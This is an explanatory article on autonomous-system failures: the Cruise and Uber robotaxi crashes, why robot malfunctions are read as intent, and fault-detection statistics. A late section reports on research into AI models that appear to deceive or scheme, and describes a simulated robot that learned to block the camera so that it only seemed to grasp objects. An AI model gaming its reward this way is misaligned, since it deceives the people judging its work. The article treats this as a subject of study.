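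Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company at least as much as the crash did. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before Cruise met regulators the next day, but nobody mentioned it in the meetings. Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, though connection problems probably spoiled it in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall, and that Cruise had by then ceased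 business operations.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Cruise's software lost a pedestrian after a violent and unusual event. Uber's software failed to recognise one who was simply walking across a road.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along a street in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, and technicians had recalibrated its sensors five days before the crash.

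The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software described her as the car approached:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
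| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and wrongly predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, it predicted, also wrongly, that she would follow the lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

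The car had room to stop even within Uber's limits on automatic braking. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared or increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and this one was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had labelled a stationary object. The woman was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible. The software now predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no warning during the delay. When it ended, the software calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. It was designed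 in that case to sound an alert and slow down gently, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The software had correctly identified the danger, so this last part was not a recognition failure. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let the braking build up four times as fast. If the car had braked under those rules from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at roughly 24 mph instead of 39.

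The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, rather than the recognition failure. She was in the driver's seat looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Blaming the operator is reasonable for a test car, since she was there because Uber expected the software to make mistakes, but the same reasoning would not apply to a taxi with no driver.

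Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a new version of the software. It reported that this version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also included other improvements, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

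### Correct responses to false descriptions

In both crashes, much of the car's behaviour would have been sensible if its description of the scene had been true. A driver has no need to brake for a vehicle travelling along the next lane, and pulling out of traffic after a minor side collision is often considerate. A weak motor or a biased encoder makes a machine miss its target, but a recognition failure can leave the car accurately carrying out the wrong plan, which makes the fault harder to spot.

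A recognition failure can easily look like a choice to an onlooker. The Cruise taxi stopped after hitting someone and then drove on, much like a driver who had decided to leave. The Uber car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact because it had begun to slow for a right turn on its planned route, but an onlooker could take this for a late attempt to avoid the woman.

Engineers can separate recognition errors from planning errors by giving the planning software a true description of the scene and running it again. Recognition alone was at fault if the software now chooses a safe manoeuvre; otherwise the planning rules were at fault too. Uber's one-second delay was a fault in the planning rules, because the car did not brake even after the software had predicted the collision. Cruise's case is less clear. The company states that with its updated collision software the taxi would have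 stayed where it was, which suggests that the right label would have been enough to prevent the movement. But a rule that lets a car move immediately after hitting an unidentified object is safe only if the label is almost always right.

### How a car could detect its own mistake

Both cars had evidence in their data that something was wrong. If an object's label changes several times in four seconds, none of the labels is very reliable. A pedestrian who disappears from the software's list in the middle of a street is almost certainly still nearby.

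One remedy is to keep a pedestrian in the software's description of the scene after it loses track of her, and to mark the area she could have reached. This area grows with time. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can be up to 3 metres away after two seconds. Someone hit by a car at 21.7 mph could be thrown at up to about 10 metres per second, so within half a second the area would have a radius of 5 metres and would probably include the taxi's lane. That could have triggered the Cruise taxi's brakes before the woman reappeared.

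The difficulty is again false alarms. On a busy street, people constantly disappear behind parked vans, and a car that braked for every place a hidden pedestrian might be would hardly move. A rule that applied only after a nearby collision or just before the car moved off from a stop would cause much less unnecessary braking. It would also have applied at the worst moment of the Cruise crash.

More recent work on self-monitoring gives limited reason for confidence. The 2025 framework by Han, Taheri and colleagues can in principle check for misclassified objects as well as damaged sensors. Tesla's degradation detector, which NHTSA is investigating for missed and late warnings, checks only for poor visibility. Even a perfect version would probably have given no warning in Tempe, where the car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact.

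A separate recognition system can be a better check, provided it does not share the first one's data and rules. The Volvo in Tempe had such a system, factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which of two conflicting commands took priority. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Uber has since moved its radars to another frequency and, with Volvo, set rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so the factory system can stay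 on while the car drives itself.

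## Why a malfunction can look intentional

A shoulder motor that can lift boxes but not crates can make a robotic arm seem to refuse work, and the Cruise taxi that moved off after hitting a pedestrian looked like a driver leaving the scene. People interpret these machines using the same cues they use to understand other people. The cues are hard to ignore, even for someone who knows that the machine has no wishes. They can also misdirect repairs, since an operator who believes that a robot lashed out may look for a saboteur or a rogue program when the cause is a loose cable.

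### Cues that make movement look purposeful

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a door. Asked to write down what happened, all but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased and fought each other. *When robots appear to have a mind* (Van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) calls this the first empirical report of anthropomorphism, which means giving human traits to nonhuman things. Heider and Simmel had planned the movement, which the paper describes as random, so the students were picking up a story already in the film. The experiment shows how little movement it takes to convey a purpose, but it did not measure how often people see a purpose where there is none.

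The psychologist Albert Michotte found that a square moving quickly away from an approaching square looked alive and seemed to have desires. This impression lasted only as long as the movement did, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020). *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) lists self-propelled, purposeful-looking movement among the cues for such impressions that later researchers identified. An object looks self-propelled if it starts or turns without anything touching it, and purposeful if it keeps heading for something.

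A working robot gives both cues whenever it moves, because its motors are inside it and its controller drives it towards targets. A fault often preserves the cues but changes the apparent target. The cup-picking arm with the loose encoder still makes one smooth, direct movement, but to a point three centimetres from the cup, as if aiming there. An intermittent fault makes a machine look even more self-propelled, because nothing visible triggers the fault.

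According to van der Woerdt and Haselager, people are especially likely to attribute thoughts and feelings to something that behaves unpredictably or looks like a possible companion. A malfunctioning humanoid robot does both. The evidence on how errors affect people's view of a robot is mixed. *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (2025) cites one study in which people felt more positive about a robot after it made errors, and another in which they found it less human-like.

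Even a pause by a robot is ambiguous, because a delay caused by a slow computer looks the same as one spent considering a move. In *Helping or watching it happen*, Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026) used recordings of people playing Tic-Tac-Toe against a humanoid robot called Epi. For two-thirds of the players, Epi sometimes waited 4 or 10 seconds before placing its ball. Epi's gaze did not help players tell the two kinds of delay apart, because its head mostly pointed at the board.

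Whether a malfunction looks intentional also depends on who is watching. *Too good to be true* (2024) cites a finding by Roselli and colleagues that people whose work requires insight into other minds, such as psychotherapists, attribute intentions to robots more often than roboticists do. Most people are good at telling deliberate human actions from accidents, but this skill may not carry over to robots, according to *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017). A technician and a passer-by can therefore watch the same malfunction and disagree about what happened, and the passer-by may be as confident as the technician.

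### A robot that cheated

In 2010, Short, Hart and colleagues at Yale tested when people see a robot's behaviour as a malfunction and when they see it as intentional. Hart summarises the experiment in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. A humanoid robot called Nico played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each participant. With some people it played fairly. With others it announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. With a third group it made three such false claims and also changed its hand to the winning symbol.

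People took the false announcements for a malfunction, but thought the robot was cheating when it changed its hand. They also engaged more with the robot that changed its hand and credited it with more agency, meaning the capacity to act towards its own goals.

People seem to have asked what sort of breakdown could produce the behaviour, and to have suspected intent when no simple one came to mind. A camera that misread the player's hand could explain a false announcement, but it would not make the robot's own hand move after the round was over. The odds do not explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. Suppose a random fault turns the robot's symbol into one of the other two. The robot would otherwise have failed to win two rounds in three, and in those rounds half of the possible changes give it a win, so a fault produces a false win one time in three. Three faults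 in a row would all do so one time in 27. A fault that garbled the announcement at random would have the same odds.

Three suspicious errors are weak evidence of cheating if cheating programs are rare. If one in 1,000 robots that make such errors has been programmed to cheat, and the rest have random faults, three errors in the robot's favour raise the chance of cheating from 0.1% to just under 3%. Cheating becomes the more likely explanation only after seven in a row.

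One of the researchers was operating Nico out of sight and made both kinds of error deliberately. Participants who saw a malfunction were therefore wrong, while those who saw cheating were right that the error was intentional, although the intention was the researcher's rather than the robot's.

Litoiu and colleagues (2015) tested whether it matters who gains from the error. As Yasuda and colleagues describe it, their robot cheated in one of four ways: to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. People were more likely to regard the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in the other three cases, both during the game and afterwards. Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have a "cheating detector" that evolved to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues point out that people also tend to blame bad outcomes on outside forces,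 which would produce the same result. Turning a loss into a tie also took a win away from the participant, but it made the robot seem less like an agent than cheating to win did.

If this carries over to ordinary faults, user complaints will be a biased sample. A shop robot that gives too much change as often as too little would probably get a reputation for overcharging, because customers who gain have less reason to suspect the robot and little reason to complain.

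Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether cheating has a special effect or whether any rude behavior has the same effect. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot behaved differently with each of four groups of 20 people the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. The researchers measured what share of each person's talking took place in those two rounds.

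| What the robot did | Average share of words spoken in the two rounds |
|---|---|
| Changed its hand and claimed the win | 35.5% |
| Insulted the participant | 15.1% |
| Cursed | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Two of the 30 rounds are 6.7% of the game, so people who saw the robot stretch its hand spoke no more than usual. People clearly said more when the robot cheated than when it stretched or cursed, but the difference between cheating and insults was not quite statistically significant. In written answers afterwards, people were more likely to describe the cheating robot as an agent than the stretching one, but the comparisons with cursing and insults were inconclusive. Cheating was also the only offence that both involved a movement and cost the player a round. The experiment supports the earlier finding that cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent, but leaves open whether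 people are especially sensitive to cheating.

People can see intent in a robot's behavior even when it does nothing suspicious. Ullman and colleagues showed 179 people videos of the board game Battleship, in which a human or a robot either played fairly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a scale of 1 to 7, cheating raised the human's intentionality rating from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. Ullman and colleagues suspect that the question confused some participants, but if the ratings are roughly right, people saw the robot's fair play as nearly as intentional as the human's.

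### Unable, unwilling or to blame

When someone fails, observers usually want to know whether the person couldn't succeed or didn't try. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that people see effort as within a person's control and ability as outside it, so they pity a student who studied hard and failed but resent one who failed after going to parties instead of studying.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested this by showing 63 people seven short videos of a NAO robot failing at tasks. In one video, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw the toy slip from its hands on the way, and the others saw the robot grasp the toy properly and then throw it away.

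Robots that seemed unwilling to try got an average agency score of 2.80 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 2.12 for those that seemed unable. Blame was also higher, at 2.04 against 1.55. The differences are real, but the scores are low. People answered "not at all" 44% of the time about the robots that seemed unable and 26% of the time about those that seemed unwilling. They were no angrier with the robots that seemed unwilling and no more inclined to put them away.

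The robots that threw things were also more surprising. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable each robot seemed, the difference in agency shrank and the difference in blame disappeared. Much of the effect may therefore come from surprise rather than judgements about effort. This makes the result more relevant to malfunctions, which are usually surprising and have nothing to do with effort.

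A real fault could easily produce the unwilling version. Suppose an arm swings a toy towards a box at one metre per second and should release it above the box. If the gripper opens 0.3 seconds late and the arm is still moving, the toy leaves the gripper at full speed, 30 centimetres past the box. An onlooker would see a firm grasp followed by a throw.

Designers can make a robot's limits easier to understand. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) tested movements designed to show both what a robot was trying to do and why it could not do it, and compared them with simply repeating the failed attempt. Such movements could help when a load is too heavy, but only if the robot has detected the problem, which it has not in a silent failure.

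People can also blame a robot for an error that involves no movement. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 students each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's performance in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 26 of them (65%) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than a vending machine.

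Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating in a scavenger hunt, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). People can blame a referee for a careless miscount without thinking it was deliberate, so we can't assume that all of the 65% who held Robovie accountable thought it meant to cheat them. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* also described the error as a lie, using the phrase "Before it lied, Robovie", although the researchers describe an incorrect assessment. Time reported that human operators in another room were controlling the robot.

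The wrong score is also hard to classify. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, sorted the errors in 201 videos into technical failures and violations of social norms. If a real robot had miscounted because of a software bug, the error would have been a technical failure, but the student who lost $20 would have seen only the broken rule.

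In all these experiments the researchers staged the errors, so the results show how people respond to simulated malfunctions. The recordings of Epi are a partial exception. Researchers chose its movements, but its interrupted motions, missed grasps and dropped balls were unplanned. Stedtler and colleagues describe players who responded by helping, for example with physical repairs or emotional support. These responses tentatively suggest that people may react to an obvious failure with sympathy rather than suspicion, but there were only 17 players and no comparison group.

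### The Unitree H1 videos

Two videos that spread widely online in 2025 each show an H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. In the clip from May, an H1 hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashes its arms and legs, dragging the crane's stand about while two men back away. In the clip from July, another suspended H1 kicks and swings in much the same way. Many viewers wrote of an "attack", and the word also appeared in some incident databases.

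The operator of the July robot gave a more mundane explanation, saying that his team had run a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that reads the robot's tilt and joint angles many times a second and commands all the joints together to keep the robot balanced.

A standing robot balances by pushing against the ground. If it leans forward, its ankles press the toes down, the floor pushes back and the body straightens. When the robot is in the air, the same command only points the toes. The lean remains, so the policy keeps sending corrections, which may keep growing, as they did in the sagging arm with the worn motor.

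Larger corrections can make the lean worse. To catch a forward fall, a robot steps forward by swinging a leg. The ground normally absorbs most of the reaction through the other foot, but when the robot is hanging, the reaction turns the torso the opposite way to the leg and tips it further forward. The policy then detects a bigger lean and commands a bigger step. If each correction made the next lean 1.3 times as large, a lean of 2 degrees would grow to about 28 degrees after ten corrections, which might take only a few seconds. The growth stops when the joints or motors reach their limits. A learned policy may behave even more erratically, because its training probably included little or no time hanging.

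If a robot is kicking violently and its foot briefly touches the floor, the floor pushes back and the whole robot lurches, along with whatever is holding it up. The robot seems to attack the people around it mainly because they are standing close to work on it, so almost any large movement is towards somebody.

On this account, nothing in the robot was broken. The policy behaved as it always does, but its designers had not prepared it for this situation, which the frame meant to protect the robot from a fall helped to create. Requiring the legs to be carrying weight before the policy could start would probably have prevented the incident.

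The explanation for the July clip is unverified. It comes from the operator, and there is no public record of the sensor readings and motor commands and no independent investigation. It is physically plausible, and he would have little reason to invent it, since it blames his own team. There is no officially confirmed cause for the May clip. The same explanation may well apply, since both robots were hanging and both thrashed, but a wrongly set tilt sensor, a joint with a false zero point or a command sent by mistake could look much the same on video.

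### How to tell a fault from a purpose

The most direct test is to remove the suspected fault and see whether the behaviour stops. For the July robot, this means lowering it until its feet carry its weight and running the same policy again, with everyone well clear. If the robot stands quietly, the operator's explanation gains support. If it still thrashes, the cause is probably something else, such as a tilt sensor that falsely reports a lean. The test must leave the robot able to act, because cutting power to the legs would stop the thrashing whether or not it was deliberate.

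Another test of purpose, suggested by William James in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), is whether something reaches the same end by different means. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that covers it, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or looks for a way round.

An engineer could test whether a robot that seems to attack people is aiming at them by putting a padded dummy on one of its four sides, chosen at random before each trial, and noting which way the robot lurches first. In a series of ten trials, aimless thrashing would match the dummy's side 2.5 times on average, and it would match seven or more times in only about one series in 285. The side is chosen at random because a robot with a bad hip may always lurch to the left, which would look like aiming if the dummy were always on that side.

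Passing this test does not prove intent, because every feedback controller reaches the same end by different means on a small scale. An arm with a worn motor, for example, draws more current and still gets to its target angle. The test therefore has to establish which outcome the machine is holding constant. If the operator's account is right, the H1's policy controls balance and takes no account of people, so tilting its torso would change its movements, but moving the people around it would not. In that case the robot's goal was to stay balanced, and it hit someone without aiming to.

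A fault can also make a robot chase people. If a programmer gets one sign wrong in the code that steers a robot away from people, the robot will steer towards them, follow them when they move and go round furniture to reach them. This behaviour would pass James's test, although nobody meant the robot to chase anyone. The engineer would fix it by correcting the sign, which again applies the test of removing the fault.

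Feeding the same inputs to the same software again also helps. If recorded sensor data produces the same commands every time, the cause lies in the program or the data. If the commands vary, the cause may be timing, failing hardware or deliberate randomness in the program. Repetition alone cannot distinguish a fault from intended behavior, because a programming error recurs as reliably as a plan. A more useful test changes something that matters under only one of the explanations. Nico's opponents could have kept playing and watched the rounds that the robot won fairly. A random fault would sometimes have spoiled those rounds too, whereas a cheating robot would have left them alone.

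### The same dispute about AI models

Researchers disagree in a similar way about AI models that appear to deceive their users or pursue hidden goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on such models with experiments from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. It argues that both fields relied on striking anecdotes, lacked a clear theory and attributed human traits too readily. The paper does not dismiss the risk, but it calls for researchers to test such claims against control conditions before using words like "scheming".

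*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) measures part of the difference between malfunction and intent by dividing a model's errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. They found that incoherence grew as models reasoned for longer, and that larger models were not reliably more coherent on hard tasks. They conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

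Measuring the variance of actions can make purposeful behavior look incoherent. In James's example, Romeo may climb the wall one night and bribe a servant the next, but the outcome is the same. Low variance does not prove purpose either, since a stuck encoder gives the same reading every time. The division is most informative when researchers apply it to outcomes and also change the obstacles.

### When a purpose passes for a fault

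People who have learned to distrust claims of robot attacks may make the opposite mistake and dismiss goal-directed behaviour as a glitch. Nico's opponents did this when they mistook a deliberately false announcement for a malfunction.

Training can produce cases that are harder to spot. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to grasp objects from the approval of people who watched it on video. It sometimes put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, so recalibrating the camera or arm would not have helped, although an engineer who saw this once could reasonably suspect bad calibration. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Nothing suggests that the robot meant to deceive anyone, but its behaviour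 earned rewards and would probably have adapted to a new camera position after further training.

Behaviour that looks intentional may also have been intended by the people who built the machine. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars exceeded US limits for nitrogen oxides on the road, one of them emitting 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen told regulators that technical issues and unexpected driving conditions were to blame, and it recalled cars to correct the supposed fault. The recall brought little improvement, which was a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. In 2015 the company admitted that its software ran the full emission controls only when it detected an official test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel. A worn catalyst or a bad sensor would not explain why the controls worked better during tests.

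## Why malfunctions in autonomous systems are hard to diagnose

Volkswagen's recall brought little improvement because it corrected a fault that the cars did not have. Repairs made in good faith can fail for the same reason, since a symptom rarely has only one possible cause. If a robotic arm misses a cup because its encoder is loose, replacing a gear will not help.

Engineers divide diagnosis into three steps: detecting that something is wrong, isolating the part at fault, and estimating the size of the fault. A monitor can detect a fault reliably but still isolate the wrong part, which makes its estimate of the fault's size wrong too.

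### Residuals and thresholds

Most detection methods calculate a residual, which is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value expected from a model or another sensor. Suppose the cup-picking arm slowly lifts a box, and a model based on the weight of the arm and the box predicts that the shoulder needs 20 newton-metres of torque. If the controller is commanding 25, the residual is +5.

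This comparison uses the torque that the controller commands because a weak motor with feedback still delivers the 20 newton-metres the box needs, so a sensor measuring the delivered torque would show nothing unusual. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (Garcia, Salguero and colleagues, 2026) bases its residual on the commanded torque for this reason.

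Residuals are never exactly zero, even in a healthy arm, so engineers set a threshold and raise an alarm only when a residual exceeds it. Suppose random errors give the healthy arm's residual a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre. With a threshold of 3, about one check in 370 on a healthy arm raises a false alarm, or one every 37 seconds at ten checks a second. A motor that has lost a fifth of its strength produces a residual of +5 and exceeds the threshold in 98% of checks, but one that has lost 9% produces +2 and exceeds it in only 16%. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts the false alarms to one every 26 minutes, but it also cuts the detection rates from 98% to 84% for the weaker motor and from 16% to 2% for the other.

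Averaging 25 checks would make even the residual of +2 stand out, but it would not remove errors in the model. If the arm and box are 5% heavier than the equations assume, the residual is +1 on every lift, the same as if the motor had lost about 5% of its strength. Such errors are normal, so Garcia and colleagues made the links of their simulated arm 5% heavier than the model's. Model errors also tend to grow when an arm moves fast, so a threshold that suits slow lifts may cause constant alarms during quick ones.

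### Two faults with the same pattern

To isolate a fault, engineers work out in advance which residuals each fault should produce, then compare the observed residuals with these predictions. The table shows the predicted residuals for three shoulder faults in the arm with the box. The camera residual is the distance between the hand's position measured by a camera and its position calculated from the encoders.

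| Fault | Torque residual while lifting | Camera residual | Torque residual while lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor delivers 80% of the commanded torque | +5 | None | +5 |
| Joint has 5 newton-metres of extra friction | +5 | None | −5 |
| Encoder has slipped by three degrees | Almost none | 3 cm | Almost none |

The camera distinguishes the slipped encoder from the weak motor and the stiff joint. But the weak motor and the stiff joint produce identical residuals while the arm lifts, so collecting more data from the same movement would not tell them apart.

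Lowering the box slowly can show whether the fault is friction or a weak motor. Friction opposes movement, so it resists the motor on the way up and helps to hold the box on the way down, when the controller needs to command only 15 newton-metres. A weak motor still has to support the full weight on the way down, so the controller still commands 25 newton-metres. This is active testing, in which the robot makes a movement chosen because each possible fault would affect it differently.

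Once a technician knows that the motor is weak, they can calculate the loss by dividing the residual by the command, which gives 5/25, or 20%. An error of 1 newton-metre in the residual would put the loss between 16% and 24%. Misdiagnosing the fault would matter more. A load that needs 40 newton-metres requires a command of 50 if the motor is weak, but only 45 if the fault is friction in the joint. If the motor is weak and accepts commands only up to 48, a technician who had diagnosed friction would wrongly expect the arm to lift the load.

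Garcia and colleagues measured how often a monitor can confuse these two faults. They simulated a six-joint Kinova arm whose second joint lost 2% to 30% of its motor torque, gained friction or vibrated. They calculated four kinds of residual and trained a separate neural network on each to identify the fault. The simplest residual compares commanded with planned torque. The second compares power, which is torque multiplied by speed. The other two are observers, which continuously calculate how the arm should be moving, given its measured position and speed. One tracks the energy of the whole arm, and the other the momentum of each joint.

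In one range of joint speeds, the network using the energy observer detected 85% of the weakest motor faults (losses of 2% to 5%), but it identified only 32% correctly and misclassified 53% as friction. With the momentum observer, the network identified at least 91% correctly at every speed. The momentum observer probably did better because it is the only one of the four that both follows the arm's actual movement in its model and gives a separate residual for each joint.

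### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, the detector catches 99 of the 100 faults. It also raises about 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks, so just under 1% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if a fault is present with probability *p*, and the detector raises an alarm in a share *d* of faulty checks and a share *f* of healthy ones, the probability that an alarm is correct is

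*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. If a fault is present in about one of every 10,000 checks, a detector that catches every fault but also raises an alarm in 1% of healthy checks will be right in only about 1% of its alarms. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% of healthy checks would make about half of the alarms correct.

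Garcia and colleagues' experiment did not have this problem because three-quarters of its test runs contained a fault. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for their rates if only one run in 10,000 were faulty.

| Residual | Fault type or healthy state correctly named | Faults missed | False alarms | Correct alarms if faults are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 81.7% | 16.2% | 5.3% | 1 in 640 |
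| Power | 84.7% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 1 in 710 |
| Energy observer | 84.6% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 1 in 250 |
| Momentum observer | 97.2% | 3.1% | 0.19% | 1 in 21 |

The 0.19% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about seven false alarms in 3,750 classifications. Garcia and colleagues trained each network five times and tested it on 750 healthy runs each time.

Repeating a check can make alarms much more reliable. If the detector in the first example had to raise two alarms in a row, about half of its double alarms would be correct, and with three in a row, 99% would be. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a box is heavier than the weight used in the model, every check during the lift will give the same false alarm, so three alarms in a row will be no stronger evidence of a malfunction than one.

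Other information can also make an alarm more credible. If a robot has just hit a door frame, the chance of a fault may rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a single alarm from the same detector is then correct half the time.

### Missing and misplaced evidence

Feedback removes much of the evidence needed for diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues' weakest friction faults added less than 0.25 newton-metres to a joint that can deliver 39. The controller compensated, and the network detected only 50% to 78% of these faults with the momentum observer, depending on the joint's speed, and 23% to 31% with the power residual. Feedback can also spread the symptoms. Because the joints of an arm pull on one another, a fault in one disturbs its neighbours. The controller corrects them too, and residuals appear in healthy joints.

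In a long chain of software, the first alarm may come from a part several steps away from the fault. Suppose a worn tyre makes a delivery robot overestimate how far it has travelled. Its laser measurements stop matching the map, and the map-matching program reports an error. An engineer who starts from that report may spend days checking the laser and the map before looking at the tyre.

Intermittent faults may leave no evidence during an inspection. If an encoder slips on one lift in 50, a technician who tries 20 lifts has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The technician would need to try 149 lifts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. After a repair, an arm that still has the fault would also pass 20 test lifts about two times out of three.

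Conditions outside the robot can produce the same readings as a fault. A box that is heavier than expected gives a torque residual of +5 newton-metres both when the arm lifts it and when the arm lowers it, and a weak motor can produce the same residual. Lifting the arm with an empty gripper distinguishes the two causes. If this takes 8 newton-metres, the weak motor needs a command of 10, which leaves a residual of +2, while the residual of a sound motor falls to zero. Cameras have a similar problem, because software can find too few details to track either when the camera is damaged or when a sound camera is pointing at a blank wall.

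Learned software adds a different difficulty, because there is no independent prediction to compare with its output. The maker of an encoder can state that its readings will be accurate to within a tenth of a degree, and anyone can check a reading against that limit. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians.

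Even a good diagnostic method depends on what the robot recorded. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) cites a figure of about 200 milliseconds for a robot to make contact in a collision, and describes an earlier monitoring system that received one camera image per second. Such a system would have a one-in-five chance of capturing an event that lasts 200 milliseconds. Complete records can also be hard to search, as Tesla found when it could not uniformly identify its own crashes.

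### A spacecraft that turns to test its camera

Lowering the box was an obvious test because there were only two faults to distinguish. Han and colleagues developed a way for a robot to choose its own tests when the evidence is less clear. For each possible fault, their method predicts what the robot's checks would show if that fault were present and the robot moved in a particular way.

They applied it to a simulated spacecraft that finds its position by photographing an asteroid modelled on Apophis. The software runs six checks on the images and the estimated motion, including how many surface details it can find, how sharp they are and how many pixels stay the same from one image to the next. It considers three faults:

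- The camera is rotating too fast for the software to follow the scene.
- The lens is damaged, and part of the image consists of random pixels.
- Extreme light or shadow hides most of the surface details.

Several of these faults can affect the same check, and its results also change with the camera's view. A healthy camera moving quickly may give the same reading as a faulty one at rest, so a fixed threshold can cause false alarms. Han and colleagues therefore simulate 30 examples of each fault at the spacecraft's current position and movement, and compare the real results with the full range of simulated ones. They then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault, raising it for faults whose simulations match the real results well and lowering it for the others.

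Turning a spacecraft's camera can help distinguish a damaged lens from a deep shadow on an asteroid. In an invented example, part of the image is missing and the two causes are equally likely. If the spacecraft holds still, the missing patch stays in the same place in either case, and the odds remain even. When the camera turns, lens damage stays in the same part of the image but a shadow moves across it. Because the software makes errors in tracking the patch, the patch appears to stay put in 90% of turns if the lens is damaged and in 20% if the cause is a shadow. One turn in which the patch appears to stay put raises the probability of damage from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A second such turn raises it to 95%.

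To choose a turn, the software gives each candidate a score:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × [*D*(fault *i*, healthy) + Σ *D*(fault *i*, fault *j*)] − penalty

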